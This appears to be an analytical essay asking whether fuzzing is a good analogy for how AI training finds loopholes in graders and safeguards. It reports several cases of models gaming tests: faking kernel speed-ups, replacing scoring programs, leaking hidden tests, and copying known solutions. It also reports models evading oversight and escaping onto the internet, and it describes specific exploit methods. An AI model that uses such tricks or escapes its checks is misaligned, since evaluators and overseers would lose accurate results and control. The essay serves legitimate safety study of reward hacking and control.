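Anthropic's dashboard lists 95 public CVE records with a description of each flaw. About 70 are memory errors, arithmetic errors or hangs, which a sanitizer or a time limit can detect. The other 25 or so include flaws involving forged certificates and ways to log in without a password. One flaw in runc, a program that starts containers, could let a malicious container image write to the host's files. A fuzzer could have detected such flaws only with an oracle written by someone who knew what the program was supposed to prevent.

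The share of flaws that suit fuzzing depends on where people look. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm, while Palo Alto Networks claims that far fewer of the flaws its own system found suit fuzzing.

A detectable flaw can still be hard to reach, but a better-aimed fuzzer could have reached most of the memory errors described here. Finding the SQLite flaw required a generator of valid queries, and finding the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws required harnesses that set up the right connection. The FFmpeg flaw from March required even less, since Anthropic's report calls the input that triggered it "fuzzed" and names an FFmpeg fuzzing harness. The flaw with 65,536 slices is the most likely to have required understanding the code. A generator that repeated slices tens of thousands of times would have triggered it, but hardly anyone would build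 one without already suspecting the problem.

By a rough estimate, therefore, about a quarter of the published finds needed an oracle based on the program's purpose, and much of the rest needed only better-aimed fuzzing. But the few memory errors with detailed public explanations may not be typical of the others. Aiming a fuzzer also takes knowledge of the program, although a person or model has to supply it only once.

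## Loopholes in the code that scores AI systems

Developers usually measure how well a language model can program by running automatic tests on the code it writes. They use similar tests in training, where passing earns a reward that makes the model more likely to repeat what it did. A test can accept a wrong answer, as GenProg's tests did when GenProg deleted features, or reject a correct one. When a test rejects correct answers, honest work earns no reward, and a model can pass only by guessing or remembering what the test accepts, or by cheating.

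### Wrong programs that passed HumanEval

HumanEval, one of the most widely used programming benchmarks in 2023, has 164 small Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) used fuzzing to check whether so few tests were enough. Its tool, EvalPlus, has ChatGPT read the reference solution and suggest about 30 difficult inputs for each task. EvalPlus then makes about 1,000 more by small random changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Finally, it uses differential testing, running the model's program and the reference solution on the same inputs and comparing their outputs.

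One task is to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't keep its elements in order. The program passed all the original tests but failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

With the extra tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its programs that had passed the original tests was wrong. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model that had been slightly behind ChatGPT, overtook it with 67.1%.

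Liu and colleagues also tried to keep only the most useful tests. GPT-4 still scored 86.0% on tests chosen to preserve code coverage, but its score fell to 78.7% on a set of only about 14 tests per task, chosen because they had exposed wrong programs by other models. So, as in ordinary fuzzing, running the faulty code was often not enough to reveal the fault.

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, or 11%, and rewrote the whole set. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected December 31 because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests used such a date, but a test that did would have rejected correct programs.

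The models in this experiment were trying to write correct programs, not searching for weak tests, and the tests happened to miss some of their mistakes.

### Correct fixes that failed SWE-bench

SWE-bench uses larger tasks, taken from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code but not the tests, which mostly come from the developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 500 tasks that experts had selected in 2024 as the most reliable. The auditors examined 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

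- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the developers' own solution. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem report never mentions, so a correct fix with any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty tests are one reason o3 would fail a task. Selecting tasks based on o3's failures also makes the audit a poor way to find tests that accept wrong answers, since models usually pass those.

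OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks.

| Share of all 731 tasks | AI agents and a researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Broken mainly because tests accept incomplete fixes | 4.1% | 9.4% |

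An independent audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, concluded that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, which is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. Even if we don't count tasks as broken when their tests accept incomplete fixes, the pass rate and the share of broken tasks add up to 103–105%. So the best model must have passed about 4–5% of the tasks even though their tests or descriptions should have made an honest solution fail.

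On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It may have guessed some of the details missing from the task descriptions, but in its written reasoning for one task, it recalled a required parameter from the project's release notes, which it had presumably read in training.

Models also copy existing solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a review in which the software company Cursor used another model to judge 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. The judge classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution. More test inputs would not catch this, because the copied code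 is correct.

### Language models told to cheat

Auditors can also look for loopholes directly. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave three language models 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told the models to pass the tests without solving the tasks, but didn't let them read the test scripts. The models found ways to cheat on 323 tasks, or 16%. One task was to set up a virtual screen, and a model passed by replacing the program that reports the screen's settings with one that printed the expected answer.

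In Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the auditor could read the scoring code. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark scores its tasks, look for eight known kinds of flaw, and write a program that exploits them. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. (The paper's introduction describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as finding tests that accept incorrect solutions. The audit actually found tests that reject correct ones.)

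Many of the most damaging flaws arose because the agent's code and the scoring code ran in the same environment, so the agent could change how the benchmark scored its work. One such flaw can affect every task in a benchmark.

Both audits included a version of Terminal-Bench with 89 tasks. Models without the test scripts cheated successfully on 13 of them, while BenchJack, which had the scoring code, could exploit nearly all. Access to the code probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the audits also used different agents and methods.

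Zhong and colleagues give a more specific example from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips. The score is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the model's program. A model that had read the scoring code slowed down the reference program and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without access to the code, no model found this trick, although the formula implies that slowing the reference program raises the score. That suggests the trick is hard to find without the code, but 49 attempts are few. If each attempt had a 6% chance of success, all 49 would still fail about one time in twenty.

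Both teams also tried to repair the benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues had one model attack a grader, a second repair it, and a third check that honest solutions still passed. The repairs reduced the success rate of previously published exploits from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal-Bench. To save time on KernelBench, they replaced the third model with a single reference solution. This check missed a repair that made the grader reject some correct solutions, because the repair blocked a standard way of loading compiled code that the reference solution didn't use.

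Wang and colleagues found that a single round of repairs at least halved the share of exploitable tasks in only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought that share below 10% in all four and to zero in two, although zero means only that their attacker found no more exploits. They think the other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, need a redesign that separates the agent from the scoring code.

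### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combines language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that each do one calculation on a graphics chip. Sakana claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same calculations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

Outsiders could not confirm Sakana's claims. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system was bypassing the correctness check. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the checking script, which allowed some kernels to escape the check.

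Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, describe a later version of Sakana's system. Each round has four steps:

1. Language models see up to five earlier kernels that passed the check, sorted from slowest to fastest, and write eight new ones.
2. Other language models pick the four that look most likely to be correct.
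3. The system runs these four on a graphics chip, compares their output with PyTorch's and measures their speed.
4. It stores the results for use in later rounds.

This search resembles GenProg's, except that language models propose the changes instead of a random process. The average speed-up on 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when Lange and colleagues left out the tasks with known loopholes. Some of the gains on the excluded tasks may have been real, but individual kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

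*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, explains one of the loopholes. KernelBench's script ran the reference program first, and the kernel under test could then receive the same memory for its output, with the right answer still in it, so a kernel that calculated only part of the answer would pass. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing among the common ways of cheating. Sakana's memory exploit was probably similar.

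Nobody needs to understand this flaw to exploit it. Suppose a model mistakenly produces a kernel that never writes its output. The kernel passes the check and is extremely fast, so the search keeps it and shows it to the models as an example to improve on. A random search that deleted lines of code could have found the same loophole. A language model might instead have recognized the loophole and used it deliberately, and the published accounts don't show which happened.

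A later case involved more knowledge of the tests. *JustGoal* (2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs of the sizes used in the tests, the kernel returned the input unchanged, which is correct if none of the numbers are negative. It appeared to be 374 times faster than the standard version. A special rule for exactly those sizes is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the sizes must have come from the task or from the model's memory.

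The case comes from *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), which tested seven models and concluded that hidden tests are essential to prevent such cheating. It also warned that a model that learns which hidden tests it failed could adjust its program to pass them without fixing the underlying error. That feedback would make the search easier, as coverage does for a fuzzer.

### METR's measurements in 2025 and 2026

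METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models often cheated on its tests. Zhong and colleagues report that METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes the task most prone to reward hacking, which is to make a training script run faster. The models' methods included searching the scoring program for information while it ran and replacing parts of it.

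METR also tested whether different instructions would prevent the cheating. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The rates are much higher than 30.4%, so METR presumably used a task that was easy to exploit. All are multiples of 5%, so METR may have done as few as 20 runs per instruction. If so, the difference between 80% and 95% is only three runs and could easily be chance. The table is still good evidence that a plain instruction did not stop the cheating.

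A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements, the time horizon, almost meaningless. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) reports three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring the attempts in which METR detected cheating.

| Scoring of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
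|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, although it might have succeeded honestly. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. Based on other benchmark results and the general trend, it believed the model's abilities were not far beyond its competitors'.

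METR defines cheating here as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, but it thinks the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

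The rate also depends on how well an evaluator detects cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was very good at recognizing clear cases of reward hacking, and that extra hidden tests helped little. Ambiguous cases may be harder to count. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation acted outside their test environments.

### How blind each search was

The clearest examples of blind search come from older and simpler systems. Rogero summarizes several that researchers at DeepMind collected. In a boat-racing game, a system learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. A simulated claw meant to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the human judge. These systems had no model of what a race or a grasp was for; they tried many actions, and training reinforced whatever scored well.

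Training can work the same way on a language model. In 2026 OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins so often. It had trained a separate model to reward answers in a "nerdy" style, and that model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained on those scores learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their answers to train later models. By this explanation, ChatGPT could have learned the habit without knowing how the scoring worked.

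The cases can be sorted by how the search produced its attempts and what it knew about the grader:

| Case | Kind of search |
|---|---|
| Wrong programs that passed HumanEval | Closest to random variation, since the models made mistakes without aiming at the tests |
| Boat race, claw and goblins | Selection by reward during training |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Selection by score, but language models wrote the kernels and may have understood the loophole |
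| GPT-5.5's kernel | Used knowledge of the test sizes |
| Audit by Zhong and colleagues | Models told to cheat, mostly without reading the grader |
| BenchJack | Model told to cheat after reading the grader |
| o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests | Used information about the grader, but possibly because of habits learned in training |

The HumanEval case is only roughly random, because a language model prompted to write a correct program makes mistakes that are far more plausible than a random generator's. The models in the audit by Zhong and colleagues weren't blind either. They couldn't read the test scripts, but they could use general knowledge of testing to predict what the scripts would check.

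The last row is the hardest to interpret because selection by reward and deliberate cheating can occur together. Rogero quotes the written reasoning of OpenAI models during training, including "We can circumvent verify to always return true." A model that reasons like this understands the grader well enough to plan around it. If the plan works, training rewards it and makes the model more likely to cheat again. A later attempt to cheat a new grader may then depend on both the model's understanding of that grader and the reinforced habit.

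A model's written reasoning only partly shows which of these matters more. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward hacking cases came with an explicit justification. A missing justification is weak evidence that the model didn't reason about cheating, because developers who penalize such reasoning in training can teach a model to hide it and keep cheating. Cheating after being told not to is also hard to interpret, because the model may have weighed the instruction and ignored it, or may be repeating what training rewarded.

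A better test would follow the same model through training. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, tested what o3 does when its instructions conflict with what the grader would score highly. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured what the grader would score highly. This is evidence that training by reward can strengthen this tendency, but it can't show how much of the cheating in METR's tests came from training and how much from the model's reasoning about the task.

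## Does the inference from programs to AI safeguards hold?

Optimization has found loopholes in evaluation code, but many of those searches relied on some understanding of the rules. How closely AI training resembles fuzzing determines whether a blind process would have found the same loopholes and whether it could get past other safeguards.

### Selection without an attacker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known argument for a resemblance in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In this fictional dialogue, a security professional imagines a program that reads one kilobyte of input. Of about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, 10¹⁰⁰ make the program misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might construct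 one. When the other speaker concludes that the danger is a clever opponent, the professional calls this almost right and replies that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Any process that systematically favours certain outcomes can push a program into states that accidents would never reach.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on selection, which AI training provides by reinforcing whatever scores well. He doesn't claim that random search finds rare flaws. His example implies a p of 10⁻²³⁰⁰, which he chose for illustration, and many real flaws are far easier to hit, as Miller's experiments with random characters showed. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that developers commonly fix the bugs that show up in ordinary testing and then release a product with holes that appear only under selection pressure.

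Gwern Branwen's essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* suggests that ignorance can help. People who know what a building is for look at the locked door and forget that a burglar could cut through the wall. Fuzz testing, evolutionary programs and the constraint solvers used in white-box fuzzing have no such assumptions about a system to mislead them. Branwen writes that they start out dumb but in the long run can be good at finding surprising inputs and reward hacks. GenProg's deletion of the trusted answer file fits this description. Branwen also claims that backdoors "must exist unless carefully engineered away", because a concept such as permission does not exist at the level of bits. That is a reason to expect flaws, but it doesn't show how often a search would find one.

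*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies the argument to AI systems that supervise others. Developers often train a main model using a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score answers. Training pushes the main model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. The essay points out that the adversary exploiting these mistakes might be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the routine that adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps. Reward models have given high scores to gibberish, so developers penalize the main model for straying too far from the model it started as.

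### Training as a neutral process

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that computer security is a poor guide to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A server has to withstand attackers who adapt to its defences, but the laws that govern training don't adapt. He argued that when a chatbot breaks its rules, a user has usually worked to make it do so, and that the chatbot doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards its own weak points. Pope also thinks perfect robustness is unnecessary. Extreme pain or starvation could make any person act badly, but people try to avoid those situations, and an AI system could likewise avoid inputs that would corrupt its values.

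One reader replied that an AI agent with a long-term goal would have a reason to get around its restrictions. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned system would be an adversary, but he thinks developers should aim to avoid creating one, which he doesn't consider an adversarial task. Another reader agreed that training is neutral but said it still searches for a program with a good score, so developers have to think about what the search might find.

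Pope is right that training has no intentions, but a fuzzer finds flaws without having any. His objection is stronger against the idea that training will select for getting past every safeguard within reach, because selection favors getting past a safeguard only if doing so raises the score. He also suggested that developers simply not reward bad actions. That would work if they always knew what they were rewarding, but a loophole in a grader can lead them to reward bad actions unknowingly.

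Later that year Pope and Nora Belrose published the essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Steven Byrnes's much more pessimistic reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). One of their arguments is that AI systems are white boxes, because a developer can inspect and change every number inside them. This access gives developers an advantage over most attackers. Critics answered that being able to see and change the numbers is very different from understanding them.

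Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares base their case on vague theory, parables and analogies. The comparison with fuzzing could be another such analogy unless the conditions that make fuzzing work also hold for AI training.

### What counts as success

A fuzzer needs an oracle that can judge each run quickly, and training by reward has one because every attempt ends with a score. The search can find a loophole if exploiting it raises the score, even though, as Pope points out, alignment researchers have no clear signal that something has broken and often disagree about what a new result means. Developers are then worse off than people who run a fuzzer, because a high score from a loophole looks like good work, while a crash is visibly a failure.

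Other safeguards may have no such oracle. If an agent escapes from its container during a mathematics exercise, the escape doesn't change its score, so training doesn't favour it, unless the agent finds something outside that helps with the exercise, such as the answers.

The score is also harder to satisfy than a crash detector. Over half the bugs OSS-Fuzz found in its first four years could only stop a program, make it hang or use up its memory. A model that crashes its grader will usually get no reward, so most of what fuzzers find would be useless to it. Yudkowsky would answer that a crash proves the designers wrong about their own system, and nobody knows what else the system might do. He notes that OpenBSD's developers treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole. SyzScope gives this view some support, since it found that 16% of seemingly minor Linux bugs could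 corrupt memory dangerously. This is a good reason to fix crashes, but weak evidence that blind search can turn a crash into a working exploit. GenProg, early game-playing systems and the smart-contract fuzzer ItyFuzz provide better evidence for that.

### Tries and partial credit

Within months of its launch, OSS-Fuzz was trying 10 trillion inputs a day. A training run probably makes far fewer attempts, since each may require a model to write pages of text or code. The attempts also differ in kind. Random bytes are good at breaking code that reads files, but a language model seldom produces them by accident. It does sometimes write a program that handles only the most obvious cases, which a weak test may accept. Measurements of p from fuzzing are therefore a poor guide to p in training, and could be too high or too low.

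Feedback can matter more than the number of attempts. The "bad!" program has the same weakness that Matt Blaze found in master-key locks, an example mentioned in Branwen's essay. These locks accept any mixture of cuts from the master key and the ordinary key, so someone with an ordinary key can work out the master key one cut at a time.

A grader that reports only pass or fail has the flag problem, so training gets no direction until an attempt happens to pass. A grader that counts passed tests or measures speed gives partial credit, and a reward model can give a slightly different score to every answer.

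Partial progress toward escaping from a virtual machine would probably not raise the score. If an escape took three steps, and a blind search had one chance in 10,000 of getting each step right, the search would need a trillion tries on average to find the complete escape. It would need only about 30,000 if each step raised the score and training preserved the progress.

### A loophole met by chance in training

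Suppose a training run has 10 million episodes, each with one attempt at a task and a score. A fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second makes that many tries in under three hours. Suppose the grader has a loophole that works on every task, and the model finds it by chance with probability p per episode. Each time the model uses the loophole, the reward doubles the odds that it will do so again.

| | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion |
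|---|---|---|
| Expected hits without reinforcement | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one hit | 99.995% | 1% |
| Average episodes until the model uses the loophole about half the time | 2 million | 2 billion |

The last row comes from adding up the waiting times. If p starts at one in a million, the first hit takes a million episodes on average. The odds then double, so the second takes 500,000, the third 250,000, and so on:

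1,000,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) ≈ 2,000,000.

After 20 hits, the odds of the model using the loophole have risen from one in a million to about even. Without reinforcement, the loophole would affect about ten episodes in 10 million, which hardly matters and might go unnoticed. With reinforcement, the model would probably use it in most episodes for most of the run.

At a probability of one in a billion, reinforcement makes little difference, because there is a 99% chance that the run never produces a first hit. Even if a hit raised the probability to two in a billion, the run would probably not produce a second. Reward can make a rare behavior common, but only after the model has produced it at least once.

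The doubling is the weakest assumption, because the effect of a hit depends largely on how much better it scores than the model's other attempts. A loophole that earns a pass has little advantage if honest attempts already pass 90% of the time, but training may reinforce it strongly if honest attempts nearly always fail. Loopholes should therefore spread most on tasks that a model can't do honestly. Rogero reports that models that don't reward hack on standard tasks may start again on harder versions, which fits this prediction, though deliberate cheating could also explain it.

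The calculation also treats p as fixed between hits. During the long wait for the second hit, p could fall as the model trains on everything else, or rise if the model learns a similar trick on an easier task.

### Failed tries and moving targets

A failed try has almost no consequences for a fuzzer. The same is usually true in training, where the model gets a low score and the next episode starts over. But a deployed system may face a defender who stops it after the first suspicious action. If each try succeeds with probability p and alerts the defender with probability d, the chance of succeeding before the first alert is p/(p + d). With p at one in a million and d at one in a hundred, that is about one in 10,000, however long the search could otherwise have continued. Blind search is therefore a poor way to get past a safeguard that alerts a defender to suspicious actions.

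But the alarms have to work. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system for over two months, first to pass messages and later with administrator rights. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. And a model that learned an exploit in training doesn't need to search for it after release.

Some breaches do far more harm than others. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* warns that people may not survive the worst failure, and so could not retrain the system and try again. By contrast, a reader who had worked at a consulting company commented on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* that companies accept some fraud every year because the losses are a tiny fraction of their costs, and that they don't pay for the most elaborate defences. An inflated benchmark score resembles this kind of fraud, but the escape of a dangerous system might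 not.

Fuzzing also relies on a target that stays the same. FAR.AI's work on Go gives some idea of what happens when the target changes. Its researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Without further training, the opponent won only about 3% of games against two other strong programs. A Go player on the team then adapted its strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, often beat one of those programs. The automated attack mostly failed against new targets, but a person who understood how it worked could quickly adapt it to one of them.

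A reward model can also change during training if people keep correcting it, but they have to notice the exploit in time. In the Go experiments, a new opponent was winning decisively after training for as little as 0.3% of the time KataGo had, or 6% against a hardened version. FAR.AI's essay suggests periodically returning the main model to an earlier version and continuing its training with the corrected reward model. The reward model then only has to prevent the same exploit from working repeatedly. If the retrained model behaves very differently from the first, that is also a sign that the first was exploiting an error.

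### Searching first and repairing

Developers can search for loopholes before training starts. Suppose they make ten times as many tries as the training run will, generate them in the same way, and repair every loophole they hit. They will almost certainly find the common loopholes, and the very rare ones probably won't turn up in training either. The loopholes most likely to escape the developers and then appear in training are in between, with about 0.095 expected hits during the training run. Each of these has only about a 3.5% chance of doing so. That worst-case chance rises to 25% if the developers make as many tries as the training run, and to 72% if they make a tenth as many.

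These figures are for a single loophole. If there are a hundred, each with the worst possible p, developers who search ten times as long as they train should still expect three or four that the search missed to appear in training. Few developers could run a search that long, and they would need a way to recognize a loophole when they hit one.

Smaller checks are much less reassuring. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident only that p is below about three in 10,000. That still allows up to about 3,000 cases of cheating in 10 million episodes, even if cheating is never reinforced.

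A repair works best when the flaw is in one known place. Zhong and colleagues' repairs stopped all the known exploits on KernelBench but left most of those on Terminal-Bench working. After OpenAI discovered what its models had been doing, it removed their administrator rights, patched the flaws they had used and continued training. According to Rogero, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system within days, and they broke out onto the internet soon afterwards. These models understood a good deal, so the case is evidence about patching, not blind search. In the discussion of Byrnes's reply, a reader asked Pope and Belrose for a reason to be optimistic beyond the feeling that "iterative design" should work.

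Patching a grader doesn't change what the model has already learned. Rogero cites research in which Anthropic found that learning to reward hack made models much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader. Reward then reinforces following instructions instead of breaking them. The method has known gaps, and researchers don't have a good understanding of why it works.

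### Four kinds of safeguard

| Safeguard | Does training reward a breach? | Partial credit | Effect of a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation code | Yes | Often | Removes a known loophole |
| Isolation software | Only if something outside raises the score | Rarely | Removes a known flaw |
| Learned filter or monitor | Only if its verdict affects the score | Usually, if it gives a numerical score | Moves the errors around |
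| Human oversight | Only if people's ratings affect the score | Sometimes | Depends on whether people learn from the case |

Evaluation code is the best match for fuzzing because the oracle is built in, a failed try loses little, and the target usually stays the same for a whole run. The inference holds here for loopholes that a model might hit by accident, such as a test that accepts an empty answer. It is much weaker for tricks like slowing down the reference program on KernelBench, which no model found without reading the scoring code.

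Fuzzing is direct evidence that isolation software has flaws, but the fuzzer syzkaller found its bugs with descriptions of the system calls, a sanitizer to report each error and an enormous number of tries. An agent in training has none of these unless it builds them, and an escape usually earns no reward. The agent is more likely to escape by understanding the system or through a configuration mistake than by accident.

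Correcting a faulty line in a program removes every failure that the line causes. A filter trained on examples to separate harmful text from harmless text can't be fixed this way, because the boundary it has learned is slightly wrong in many places. Training it on newly found mistakes moves the boundary without making it exact. A low error rate on ordinary text also gives little assurance if an optimizer is choosing the text.

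FAR.AI's essay contrasts learned systems with ordinary software, where security has improved over time and most attackers can no longer find a way to take over a major operating system remotely. FAR.AI's researchers knew of no learned system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Automated searches have also led language models to answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. The conclusion of the inference therefore seems to hold for learned filters, at least when their verdicts affect the score, but the evidence comes from machine learning research, and the record of fuzzing adds very little to it.

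The essay includes two caveats. Most of the research concerned small changes to images, and a safeguard may tolerate many harmless errors. For example, if someone tampers with a road sign, a self-driving car that circles the block does far less harm than one that crashes. The essay's subjective estimates are a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that they never will.

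Pope suggests combining several models that check each other, which would turn a method that works 99% of the time into one that almost always works. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful texts and their mistakes are independent, only one harmful text in 10,000 gets past both. But if both miss the same texts, the second filter adds nothing. FAR.AI's researchers warn that an input that fools one model often fools others. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a password file protected by seven keys hidden in seven places. An attacker who has found two keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk. Checks of very different kinds, such as testing a model's behaviour and examining its internal workings, should fail together less often.

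Human oversight is the safeguard least like a program. A person can't judge millions of attempts and may become suspicious after the first strange one. Training that rewards human approval can still produce behavior that fools people, as it did with the simulated claw that only seemed to grasp a ball. A reward model makes this easier because it can imitate human ratings in any quantity. Outside training, the main threat is persuasion by a system that understands its audience, and fuzzing provides no evidence about that.

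Yudkowsky recommends that a system wait for an operator's approval before using a new capability it discovers, because an operator who has to press a stop button may be too slow. This protects against inattention but not against an operator who approves something harmful by mistake.

### Proof as a remedy

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes replacing some of this testing with proof. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

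A proof that covers every input makes p and the number of tries irrelevant. It holds whether the search is blind or intelligent, and avoids the exponential growth in testing needed to find ever rarer flaws. CompCert and seL4 show that such proofs are possible for real software.

The difficulty is stating what to prove. GenProg's empty list would satisfy a specification that only requires a sorting program's output to be in order. A complete specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, which rules out this trick. Writing a complete specification is easy for sorting, but not for a task like "fix the problem described in this report".

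Proof is a realistic option for isolation software if the software has fewer features. Careful code review without proofs involves the same trade-off. In Yudkowsky's sequel, the security professional says that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu does, because its developers couldn't review that much code so carefully.

Proofs about learned filters were still narrow in 2023. FAR.AI's researchers cite DensePure, a method that guarantees that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter a classifier's answer. It gave correct, guaranteed answers for 77.8% of test images, but only 54.6% when the permitted change was three times as large, though still too small for a person to see. The best classifier without any guarantee was right on 91.0% of unaltered images. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object. A guarantee for a text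 filter would have to cover every way of rewording a harmful request, and nobody has a mathematical definition of those.

Human oversight is even harder to verify, because the world model would have to include the overseer. If the model wrongly assumed that reviewers always notice a misleading report, the proof could be valid even though the system was unsafe.

FAR.AI's researchers take some hope from cryptography, where defenders eventually gained the advantage over attackers. The encryption standard DES, from 1975, was broken in 1999, but its successor AES, adopted in 2001, has survived intense scrutiny. However, most AI safeguards lack the exact definition and single narrow task that AES has.

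Yudkowsky argues that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, however confident they are that their defences will make it fail. He compares this to a well-designed login system, which stores only scrambled passwords that are useless for logging in, so a thief who reads the file still can't use it. The closest existing approach may be imitation learning, which trains a model to copy human examples instead of maximizing a score. FAR.AI's essay rates its risk of exploitation as low to medium, compared with high for training on a reward model. But a model trained only to imitate people will not become much more capable than they are.
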